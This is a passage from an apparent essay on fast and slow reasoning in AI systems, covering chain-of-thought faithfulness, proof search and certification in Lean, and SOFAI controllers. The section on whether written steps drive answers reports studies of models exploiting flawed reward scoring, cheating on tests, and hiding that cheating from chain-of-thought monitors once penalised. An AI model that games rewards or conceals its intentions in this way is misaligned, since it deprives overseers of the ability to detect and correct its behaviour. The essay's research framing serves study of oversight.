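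Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method reveals only part of the processing, and that it gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model in the example also answered immediately and explained afterwards. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before answering, it could have used that text to produce later tokens, and carrying might have been part of the calculation. A chain of thought can therefore be a better guide to the process than an explanation requested afterwards, if the model uses what it writes.

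The last-digit path is also hard to classify as intuition or rule. Its results are exact and depend only on the final digits, as a rule's would, but the model did not report it. Here too, we can learn little about the kind of processing inside a system from what it can report.

People make similar mistakes when they explain their own choices. In the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. They gave reasons such as the quality of the fabric, and nobody mentioned the position. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most did not notice, and many explained why they had preferred that face. Wason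 and Evans had found people equally ready to justify their answers in reasoning experiments.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that such findings don't discredit every verbal report. People who think aloud during a task can often report the contents of their working memory accurately, but they have to guess at causes that never entered it. The same distinction is useful for language models, where it separates intermediate results that the model needs to write down from influences that work within a single pass.

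### Whether the written steps drive the answer

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions information that changed its answer. They inserted hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the suggested option, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

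They also trained a model in settings where a flaw in the scoring let it earn rewards for wrong answers. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts. In most of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, so an overseer who relied on the text would have missed nearly all of the exploitation. The model often wrote arguments for the wrong answer instead.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning works much better when the misbehaviour takes planning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model trained on programming tasks sometimes wrote openly about cheating the tests. A second model that read this reasoning caught 95% of the systematic cheating they examined, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions and outputs. The same year, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when a hint was so complicated that a model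 had to calculate to use it, the model usually wrote out the calculation.

The Tower of Hanoi suggests that a model's chain of thought is most trustworthy when the task is too long for the model to do without it. The model can't hold hundreds of moves in one pass, so it has to write the positions somewhere in its text, where a reader can check them. It has no need to write about a simple hint, because it can follow one in a single pass.

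*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports another kind of mismatch, in which the text is right but the final answer doesn't reflect it. Yang and Wang gave 12 models engineering problems, some of them physically impossible, and let them label each answer "solved" or "cannot solve". One problem involved a steel beam under a load that would make it collapse. Claude Opus 5 accepted 19 of the 20 impossible beams in the main test, although it calculated the collapse load precisely when asked for it separately.

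Three models together accepted 74 impossible beam and disk designs. In 27 of those replies, all from two versions of Claude Opus, the model wrote that the limit had been exceeded, or gave numbers that showed it, but still labeled the problem "solved". The problems left an assumption about the beam's support unstated, which might explain the errors. But when Yang and Wang stated it, Opus 5 still accepted 16 of 20 impossible beams, and in 13 of those replies it wrote that the design was infeasible. When asked only whether each design in a new set was feasible, it rejected every impossible one. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, rejected all 70 impossible designs they received in the original tests.

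The models' hidden reasoning may have differed from these visible replies. The results still matter for anyone who connects a model to other software, because a program that read only the label would have forwarded the design despite a problem that a person reading the reply would have seen.

### Reading the reasoning to oversee a model

People who oversee AI systems have strong grounds to investigate when a model's written reasoning describes a plan to cheat, because a model is unlikely to write such a plan unless it is related to what the model does. Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that the model is behaving well, particularly when the model could have produced the answer without writing anything.

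An overseer can test a model's chain of thought as well as read it. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this by inserting mistakes into the reasoning or cutting it short. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the text. They found that the degree of dependence varied widely from task to task, so a model that relies on its written reasoning in one task may not do so in another.

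Training can also stop the written reasoning from showing what a model intends. Baker and colleagues penalised the model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the penalty was strong, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Developers who want to use the reasoning to detect cheating therefore have to resist penalising the model for what it writes there.

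## Mathematical proof: networks that propose and programs that check

A program can check every move in the Tower of Hanoi and every step of a mathematical proof. A short rule also gives the next move in the Tower of Hanoi, but no practical rule gives the next step of a proof, so something has to propose it. In the best-known AI systems for mathematics, a neural network does this, and symbolic programs do up to three other jobs: supplying the training signal, taking part in the search for a proof, and certifying the finished result. Which of these jobs a program does matters for architecture, because a program that only checks finished proofs is not part of the reasoner.

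### How slow search becomes quick judgement

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber described a training method called expert iteration and applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Given a position, a network suggests moves. A search program follows the suggestions several moves ahead and usually finds something better than the network's first choice. The network then trains on the moves that the search chose, so the next search starts from better suggestions. Anthony and his colleagues compared the network to System 1 and the search to System 2.

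DeepMind's AlphaZero, from the same year, used this kind of loop for chess, shogi and Go, starting with nothing but the rules. For each position, its network gives every legal move a probability P(a) and predicts the result of the game, v. The search then tries out 800 continuations, at each point choosing the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n_a)

Here Q(a) is the average predicted result of the continuations that began with move a, n_a is the number of those continuations, N is the total number for all moves, and c sets how much to explore. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

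Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search spends 200, 560 and 40 of its 800 tries on them. Those proportions, 25%, 70% and 5%, become the network's new targets. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log P(a)

where z is the actual result of the game and π_a is the search's proportion for move a. When a similar position comes up again, the second move will be nearer the top of the network's list before any search begins.

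DeepMind measured how much this achieves with AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program that plays only Go. Without any search, its network had an Elo rating of 3,055, almost as high as the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which beat a professional in 2015 using search. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By Elo's formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. Years of slow computation had produced a network with very good fast judgement, but adding search still made the program far stronger.

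The same idea works for written reasoning. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a language model write out its reasoning on many questions, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, and trained the model on them. The reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models is closely related. These methods improve the written steps, but a model can also learn to solve problems without writing them. Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber (2024) took a small language model that wrote out long multiplication and removed the steps from its training examples a few at a time. The model learned to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps, whereas direct training on the answers failed beyond four digits.

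This is roughly how the London visitor's habit forms, and it seems to have limits. Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta trained a model on answers from several slow procedures. The model learned to do some tasks immediately, such as joining the last letters of several words, but not to solve school maths problems that way. These may need more steps than the network can carry out in a single pass.

### The missing midpoint

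AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University published in 2024, divides the work of proving geometry theorems between a language model and a deduction program. One example is a problem that Euclid solved, which is to prove that if sides AB and AC of triangle ABC are equal, then the angles at B and C are equal.

1. The deduction program applies its rules to AB = AC and derives everything it can. The conclusion isn't there.
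2. The network suggests adding a point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The program runs again. Now BD = DC, because D is the midpoint, AB = AC as before, and both halves of the triangle share the side AD. Triangles ABD and ACD therefore have three equal sides, so they are congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.

If the program still fails, the network adds another point. A problem from the 2015 International Mathematical Olympiad took three.

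The division makes sense because the deduction rules never introduce points. A fixed set of points yields a limited number of facts, and a program can derive them all. But one could add infinitely many points, and most would be useless. The division doesn't quite fit the usual picture of the two systems, though. William James distinguished reasoning from association by the ability to pick out the right feature of an unfamiliar problem, and here the network does that when it chooses which point to add.

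The deduction program also produced the training data. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, let the program derive what it could, and traced each conclusion back to the premises it needed. Some proofs used a point that the theorem doesn't mention, just as the statement about B and C doesn't mention D. The network learned to suggest such points from about nine million examples, and its training included no human proofs.

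AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 Olympiad problems. Without the network, its deduction program solved 14, or 18 with hand-written advice about which points to add. The network clearly helped, but perhaps by less than these differences. Later in 2024, Shiven Sinha and colleagues solved 21 of the same problems without a network by combining a similar deduction program with Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s.

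### Lean and AlphaProof

AlphaGeometry's formal language covers only part of geometry, whereas Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, can express almost any mathematics. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) chose Lean mainly for its library, Mathlib, which holds a large body of checked definitions and theorems.

In Lean a statement is a type, much as "whole number" is a type in other programming languages, and a proof is an object of that type. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. So if h is a proof of P, and f is a proof that P implies Q, then f(h) is a proof of Q. A relatively small program called the kernel checks that the types match. The check doesn't depend on what P and Q are about, so it is symbolic processing in the strictest sense.

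People rarely write these objects by hand. They give Lean a command, such as "use induction on n", and Lean shows what remains to prove. de Moura (2025), who started Lean in 2013, compares this process to an interactive game, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof treats it as one. The position is what remains to prove, each move is a command, and the player wins when nothing remains. Lean rejects illegal moves. As in AlphaZero, a network suggests moves, a tree search explores them, and the network trains on the proofs that succeed.

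At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, during which AlphaProof generated variations of the problem and trained on the ones it could prove. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold, with proofs written in ordinary mathematical English within the contest's time limit. Neither model used Lean to find its proofs, so searching for proofs in Lean was evidently a good way to reach this level but not the only one.

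### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the work took months, with an expert repeatedly guiding the model. Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

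There was no conventional paper. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, considers likely to be more Lean than people have ever written. Nobody could read all of it in a day, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The certification rests on four checks:

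1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before, so nobody could have tailored it to the proof.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
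4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in other programming languages.

The last check guards against mistakes in Lean itself, such as a bug it had in the summer of 2026. Two of the extra checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately confirmed that all 175,187 files compile and that the theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms.

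A proof can be fully explicit yet too long for anyone to take in, though people usually expect to be able to follow explicit reasoning. Anyone can inspect any step of this one, but the mathematician Alex Kontorovich told Golden that he trusted the computer's check without yet understanding the proof. Anthropic staff and Claude cut the code to about 76,000 lines within five days, making it more than 200 times shorter. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and leaves thirteen of the necessary statements unproved.

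### 722 manuscripts and a sign error

OpenAI's results from October 2026 involved much less human guidance. An unreleased model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of them. Almost all came from one AI agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service.

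The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on the first one's construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code, though about 45% of the manuscripts did. Lean's kernel catches this kind of error, which a tired reader can miss.

Having Lean code is not the same as having a checked theorem, however. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as

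aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3

This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. At least no proof of it would compile. A mistake that makes a theorem easier than intended is more dangerous, because the wrong theorem may then have a valid proof. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main result. For one of these, from a paper on a 1960 conjecture, the code proves only a corollary.

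A newer case has a similar gap. In papers dated December 4, 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have its smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the Lean proof covers one counterexample, while the papers argue that there are infinitely many. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but people still have to check the rest of the argument.

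### A theorem about searching

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 concerns symbolic search itself. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z", each with three variables. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices to try. The hypothesis was that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, so none can do fundamentally better than trying every choice.

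OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running time, as Lance Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), grows essentially as

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c, but this happens very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 1 when n = 2¹⁶, one half when n = 2²⁵⁶, and one sixteenth when n = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm with this bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The theorem matters for theory, but the algorithm won't replace the symbolic solvers that engineers use.

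The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic had its own refutation, also with a Lean proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then helped improve the presentation.

### Who did what

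The table separates the network's work from the jobs that symbolic programs did.

| System | Network | Symbols in training | Symbols in the search | Symbols in certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Suggests moves, predicts results | Rules decide who won | Tree search over legal moves | None needed |
| AlphaGeometry | Suggests new points | Deduction program writes the examples | Deduction program derives the consequences | Each step follows a valid rule |
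| AlphaProof | Suggests proof steps | Lean accepts or rejects proofs | Lean carries out each step of a tree search | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | Finds the proof with a mathematician | Probably checkers of some kind | Unclear | Lean and independent checkers |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | Finds the proofs, mostly from one prompt | Probably checkers of some kind | Unclear | Lean, for about 45% |
| Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm | Finds the core algorithm | Probably checkers of some kind | Unclear | Lean |

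The "unclear" entries matter most here, because a certificate covers only the finished code, not how anyone found it. The evidence about OpenAI's manuscripts is indirect. OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them, so for many results the English argument must have come before any complete formal version. The model may still have run calculations or checked fragments along the way.

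Checking during the work helps. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) gave Claude a live view of Isabelle, another proof assistant, and asked it to formalise a recent theorem in financial mathematics. Claude finished in three weeks, with more than 100,000 lines. Traytel knew little about the subject and mostly encouraged the model to keep going, so the corrections must have come largely from Isabelle. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) expect AI systems to work this way routinely, testing their steps in Lean as they go and dropping the ones that fail.

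### Does the reasoner need a symbolic part?

AlphaGeometry is the best case for saying yes. The network's suggestion of a midpoint proves nothing without the deduction program, which takes part in every problem. If the whole system is the reasoner, then part of the reasoner is symbolic. But AlphaGeometry shows only that this design works, and the 2025 Olympiad results show that other designs work too. In a 2022 article, Fortnow imagined combining machine learning with symbolic tools to fill in the details of his proofs. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he admits he didn't imagine that models would find the proofs themselves in less than five years.

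A symbolic training signal is weaker evidence that a reasoner needs a symbolic part. After training, the network no longer needs the checker, just as Lake and Baroni's network no longer needed the program that generated its practice languages. A defender of hybrids could reply that the network might never have become so good without exact feedback. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how to build a reasoner, not about what the finished reasoner needs.

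Certification has a different value, which has little to do with how the mind works. If a network finds a correct proof in only 1% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

This is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. MAKER used voting to complete a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi, but voting would fail here because the right answer isn't the most common one. With a proof checker, one correct attempt is enough. The checker is even more important for long proofs. If each of 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, all of them would be right about once in 24 million tries. With a checker, the model can find the faulty lines and repair them.

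Symbols are still important to the network, which writes mathematics in English with equations or in Lean and could hardly state the Riemann hypothesis without them. But it writes these symbols outside itself, as a mathematician writes them on paper. Designers who want new proofs now have little reason to build a separate symbolic reasoner into the network. If they want to rely on those proofs, they have a very good reason to add an external symbolic checker and have a person read the statement of the theorem.

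## SOFAI: a controller that chooses between fast and slow solvers

AlphaZero tries out 800 continuations before every move, even when the right move is obvious. SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), a design from IBM and several universities, adds a controller that decides when slow thinking is worth the extra computation. Its designers took the idea directly from Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

Booch, Fabiano and colleagues proposed the research programme in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2020), but reported no experiments. They drew a "very loose parallel" between System 1 and machine learning, and between System 2 and symbolic AI. The parallel was loose partly because they thought machine learning still lacked the common sense and basic understanding of cause and effect that System 1 has. Much of the paper consists of open questions, such as what should trigger a switch to System 2 and when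 System 2 should return a problem to System 1.

### How the controller decides

A SOFAI system has at least one fast solver, which answers from past experience, and usually a slow solver, which reasons or searches. A "model of self" records each past decision, which solver made it, and how well it turned out. The fast solver always runs first, and the slow one runs only if the controller calls it, as in default-interventionist theories of human reasoning. In CLARION, by contrast, both levels contribute to each choice.

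Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (2025), give the procedure for a system that crosses a grid one move at a time. Here it is with invented numbers:

1. The fast solver proposes a move with a confidence of 0.8. In the past, 70% of its moves broke no constraint. The controller's trust is the lower of the two numbers, 0.7.
2. The designer has set a risk aversion between 0 and 1. If trust is above it, and the path so far is going about as well as earlier ones, the controller accepts the move. Suppose risk aversion is 0.75, so the controller looks further.
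3. The slow solver usually takes 20 milliseconds, and 200 remain. Its cost is 20/200 = 0.1. A cost above 1 would mean there was no time, and the controller would accept the fast move.
4. Past results suggest a reward of 0.60 from the slow solver and 0.45 from the proposed move, on a scale that makes rewards comparable with costs. The slow solver runs if

gain ≥ cost − reflection

With reflection at 0, the gain of 0.15 exceeds the cost of 0.1, so the slow solver runs. If only 80 milliseconds remained, the cost would be 0.25 and the controller would keep the fast move. Very occasionally, the controller skips the comparison and picks a solver at random to gather experience.

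The reflection term corrects the controller when it relies too much on the fast solver. According to *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (2025), the controller reviews the most recent fifth of its stored paths after every 25 paths. It keeps each path up to the fast solver's first move, rebuilds the rest with the slow solver alone, and compares the results. If the slow solver would have done better, the reflection term increases. In the 80-millisecond case, a value of 0.12 would lower the threshold from 0.25 to 0.13, so the slow solver would run after all.

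SOFAI's controller is one answer to De Neys's question of what triggers deliberation. It uses past averages to decide whether to call the slow solver, so it doesn't need the slow solver's answer first. But its decisions are limited by the quality of its records, and it may accept a wrong answer that the fast solver gives with high confidence on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

### Crossing a grid

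In the grid experiment, the system loses 4 points for each move and 50 for each broken constraint, and gains 10 for reaching the goal. Each move has a one-in-ten chance of going wrong. At the start, the system has no information about where the goal or the penalties are.

The fast solver picks the move with the best record. The slow solver is a model of how people choose between options. It has two estimates for each move, one for safety and one for speed, and its attention switches back and forth between them. At each step it adds up how much better or worse each move looks than the others, until one move's total reaches a threshold. These are the averages over ten grids, with 500 paths in each:

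| Solver | Path length | Reward | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 21.6 moves | −622 | 26 ms |
| Slow solver alone | 11.5 moves | −208 | 236 ms |
| SOFAI | 16.3 moves | −156 | 100 ms |

The slow solver finds shorter paths than SOFAI, and the fast solver is quicker, although *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes SOFAI as better than either solver on every measure. SOFAI did beat the slow solver on all three measures when the fast solver made a quarter of its moves at random, which kept it from looping.

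Removing the slow solver also deprives the fast solver of good examples. In *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022) point out that SOFAI's fast solver can draw on paths the slow solver found, which it doesn't have when it works alone. In their version, the slow solver made most of the moves at first, and the fast solver overtook it after about 450 paths. This resembles the London visitor's habit and the training of fast networks on slow search, except that here the only change is a growing store of past moves.

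SOFAI saves time more reliably than it improves quality. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues ran further tests with thirty combinations of settings and the same number of penalised moves as in the main experiment. In all thirty, SOFAI was faster than the slow solver but earned a worse average reward. With one fewer penalised move and a fast solver that never moved at random, it roughly matched the slow solver's reward in a fifth of the time.

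None of these tests removes the controller. Switching off reflection usually made the reward slightly worse, but sometimes improved it. Raising risk aversion from 0 to 1 increased the slow solver's share of moves from 22% to 34% and cut broken constraints from 1.75 to 0.94 per path. This shows that the setting works, but calling a better solver more often might help even at random moments. Showing that the controller picks the right moments would require comparing it with one that calls the slow solver equally often at random.

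### Planning with a language model and a symbolic planner

Planning is a better test of the parallel with neural and symbolic AI. *Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023) used Plansformer, a small language model trained on planning problems, as one of its fast solvers, and Fast Downward, a symbolic planner that searches for a sequence of actions, as its slow solver. On 700 block-stacking problems, with a limit of 60 seconds each, Fast Downward alone solved 586 and SOFAI with Plansformer solved 671. But a plan counted as a solution if it met half the goals, and the average time rose from 12.3 to 18.7 seconds.

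They also tried 240 problems about what several agents know. For instance, one agent may have to find out which way up a coin lies in a locked box without another agent learning it. Here the fast solver reused the plan from the most similar problem solved so far, instead of using a neural network. A symbolic planner alone solved 149 problems, and SOFAI solved 222. A control version that reused a stored plan at random solved 181, since an arbitrary old plan often works when it only has to meet half the goals. Nearly half of the improvement therefore didn't depend on finding a similar problem.

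The 2025 article required fully correct plans. It gives results for 100 problems in each of six domains, including the Tower of Hanoi:

| Planner | Correct plans | Shortest possible plans | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer | 71% | 68% | 2.2 s |
| Fast Downward | 76% | 76% | 17.1 s |
| SOFAI with Plansformer and Fast Downward | 84% | 81% | 8.7 s |
| LPG, another symbolic planner | 100% | 46% | 0.7 s |
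| SOFAI with Plansformer and LPG | 100% | 76% | 2.4 s |

Plansformer and Fast Downward work better together than either does alone. But LPG alone solved every problem and was faster than Plansformer, which serves as the fast solver. The only benefit of adding Plansformer to LPG was shorter plans, because Plansformer's correct plans are nearly always the shortest possible. Symbolic search is fast when there is little to search. On the Tower of Hanoi, Fast Downward solved every problem in an average of 0.06 seconds, while Plansformer took 2 seconds and solved 38%.

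SOFAI can also check a plan with little computation by simulating it, so the controller doesn't have to rely on the fast solver's confidence. Checking an essay or a medical diagnosis would be much harder.

### Two language models and a checker

Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, made both solvers language models. The fast one answered directly and the slow one reasoned at length. One task was to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour. A program scored each attempt as

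correctly coloured connections / all connections

If A is connected to B and C, B to C, C to D, and D to E, then giving A, C and E one colour and B and D another scores 4/5, because A and C are connected but share a colour. The program listed any such clashes and the fast model tried again, up to 15 times. If it still failed, the controller called the reasoning model.

This system solved 42% of the problems on graphs with 25 points, while the reasoning model alone solved 2% and took longer. It fixed 70% of the faulty programs in Python and 73% in C++, compared with 37% and 40%. All the models were small, with about eight billion weights, so we can infer little about current systems from these percentages.

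The comparison is also uneven, because the reasoning model working alone got neither the checker's feedback nor repeated attempts. It solved only 2% of the colouring problems, so calling it as a last resort can't have added much there, and most of that gain probably came from feedback and retries. When the controller showed the reasoning model the failed attempts, this helped it fix faulty programs but made it worse at colouring. Khandelwal and colleagues suspect this is because a bug needs a local repair, while a bad colouring may have to be redone from scratch.

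### Choosing how long to reason

A single model with adjustable reasoning effort can replace the two solvers, but someone or something has to set the effort. In the simplest case, the user does. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on more than 78,000 questions that call for one decision, such as whether a message is phishing. Jev, a model that returns probabilities in one pass without writing anything, was right 72.6% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, which can't switch its reasoning off, reached 81.1% at its lowest setting, at about 70 times the cost of a fast language model. Because Jev and Claude Opus 5.5 are different models, reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

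Long reasoning can be wasted on easy questions. In *When2Think*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared small models on sets of maths problems, counting a problem as solved if any of three attempts was right. On school-level problems, a model trained to reason at length solved 79.4% using 590 tokens per answer, while a related model that gives shorter answers solved 84.3% using 360. On problems from a hard competition, the long reasoner solved 46.0% and the shorter-answering model solved 22.7%.

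They then trained the long reasoner to decide for itself whether to reason and for how long. In training, a correct answer earned a bonus in proportion to

λ = exp(−αT / τ)

where T is the number of tokens the model used, τ is the average number that a reference model needed for the same question, and α is 0.9 times the reference model's success rate. A correct answer without reasoning earned the full bonus, λ = 1. If the reference model always succeeds, reasoning of average length leaves λ at 0.41. If it succeeds one time in ten, λ is 0.91. Long reasoning therefore loses much of the bonus on easy questions and little of it on hard ones.

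After training, the model solved 56.0% of the competition problems with 27.9% fewer tokens. Its accuracy on the school-level problems also improved, to 85.7%, but it used 1,052 tokens instead of 590, so learning when to think didn't simply reduce its thinking on easy questions.

Different steps of one task can also need different amounts of reasoning. In *DualSpec*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied research agents, which alternate between writing search queries and choosing pages to open. With full reasoning, one agent answered 63.1% of 103 test questions correctly. It scored 57.3% when it skipped reasoning before writing queries and 64.1% when it skipped reasoning before choosing pages. These are differences of only six questions and one, but a second model showed the same pattern. A system that used this difference between steps ran up to 3.28 times faster at similar accuracy.

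A controller can also choose between models of different sizes. *System Switch* (2026) describes ReDAct, which uses a small language model by default and switches to a larger one when the small model's uncertainty about a decision passes a threshold. Using the larger model for about 15% of decisions was enough to match the performance of using it for all of them on two sets of simulated tasks.

### Two proposals for hybrids

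All of these methods use neural networks for both fast and slow thinking. Sun (2024), in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, argues that neural networks cover only the implicit half of the mind. He proposes using language models for the implicit part of an architecture such as CLARION and adding symbolic processes for explicit reasoning, along with motives and other features he thinks language models lack.

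Sun treats language models as intuition because both grow out of a great deal of repeated experience, and both produce words one at a time without examining every alternative. Language models can also handle symbols to some extent, but he thinks implicit processes in people can too, so he sees no need to credit the models with explicit ones. Later developments have weakened this part of the argument. Language models now write proofs that pass a symbolic checker, and Llama's variables show that a network can develop symbol-like states of its own. Sun could reply that these are still implicit, but then implicit processes can do much of what he reserves for the symbolic level. The paper argues for a design and does not report a test of a finished system against a language model alone.

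*Dual-process theories of thought as potential architectures for developing neuro-symbolic AI models*, an opinion paper in Frontiers in Cognition (2024), proposes combining neural and symbolic parts according to default-interventionist, parallel or hybrid theories of reasoning. SOFAI with a symbolic planner is already default-interventionist. In one hybrid design, a shallow monitor runs continuously and triggers deeper analysis when it detects a conflict. The paper sensibly adds that engineers should not copy the human errors these theories were meant to explain. It does not report building or testing any of the designs.

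### Two representations, or computation in the right place?

SOFAI's results fit two explanations. The solvers may complement each other because they represent problems differently, or the system may benefit from using computation on problems where it helps.

Most of the evidence favours the second explanation, because the gains also appear when both solvers represent problems in the same way. In the grid, both solvers use numerical estimates of reward, and the slow solver's estimates came from reinforcement learning. In the problems about agents' knowledge, both use symbolic plans. In Khandelwal and colleagues' system, both are neural networks, though the checker is a symbolic program.

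Plansformer and Fast Downward are the best case for the first explanation. If a checker catches every wrong plan, a pair of solvers fails only when both fail. On the block-stacking problems in the 2025 article, Plansformer solved 68% and Fast Downward 51%. If their failures were unrelated, together they should solve

1 − 0.32 × 0.49 ≈ 84%

and SOFAI solved 83%. The two evidently fail on different problems. But two symbolic planners can also differ in this way. LPG solved every problem that defeated Fast Downward.

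To separate the explanations, an experimenter could build neural–neural, symbolic–symbolic and mixed pairs from solvers that have similar success rates and use similar amounts of computation, and give every pair the same controller, checker and computing time. The two solvers in each unmixed pair should use quite different methods, as Fast Downward and LPG do. Otherwise, the mixed pairs might do better only because their methods are more varied. If using two kinds of representation helps, the mixed pairs should solve more problems. If it matters only which problems get the extra computation, all the pairs should do about equally well, and all should do worse when the controller calls the slow solver just as often but at random.
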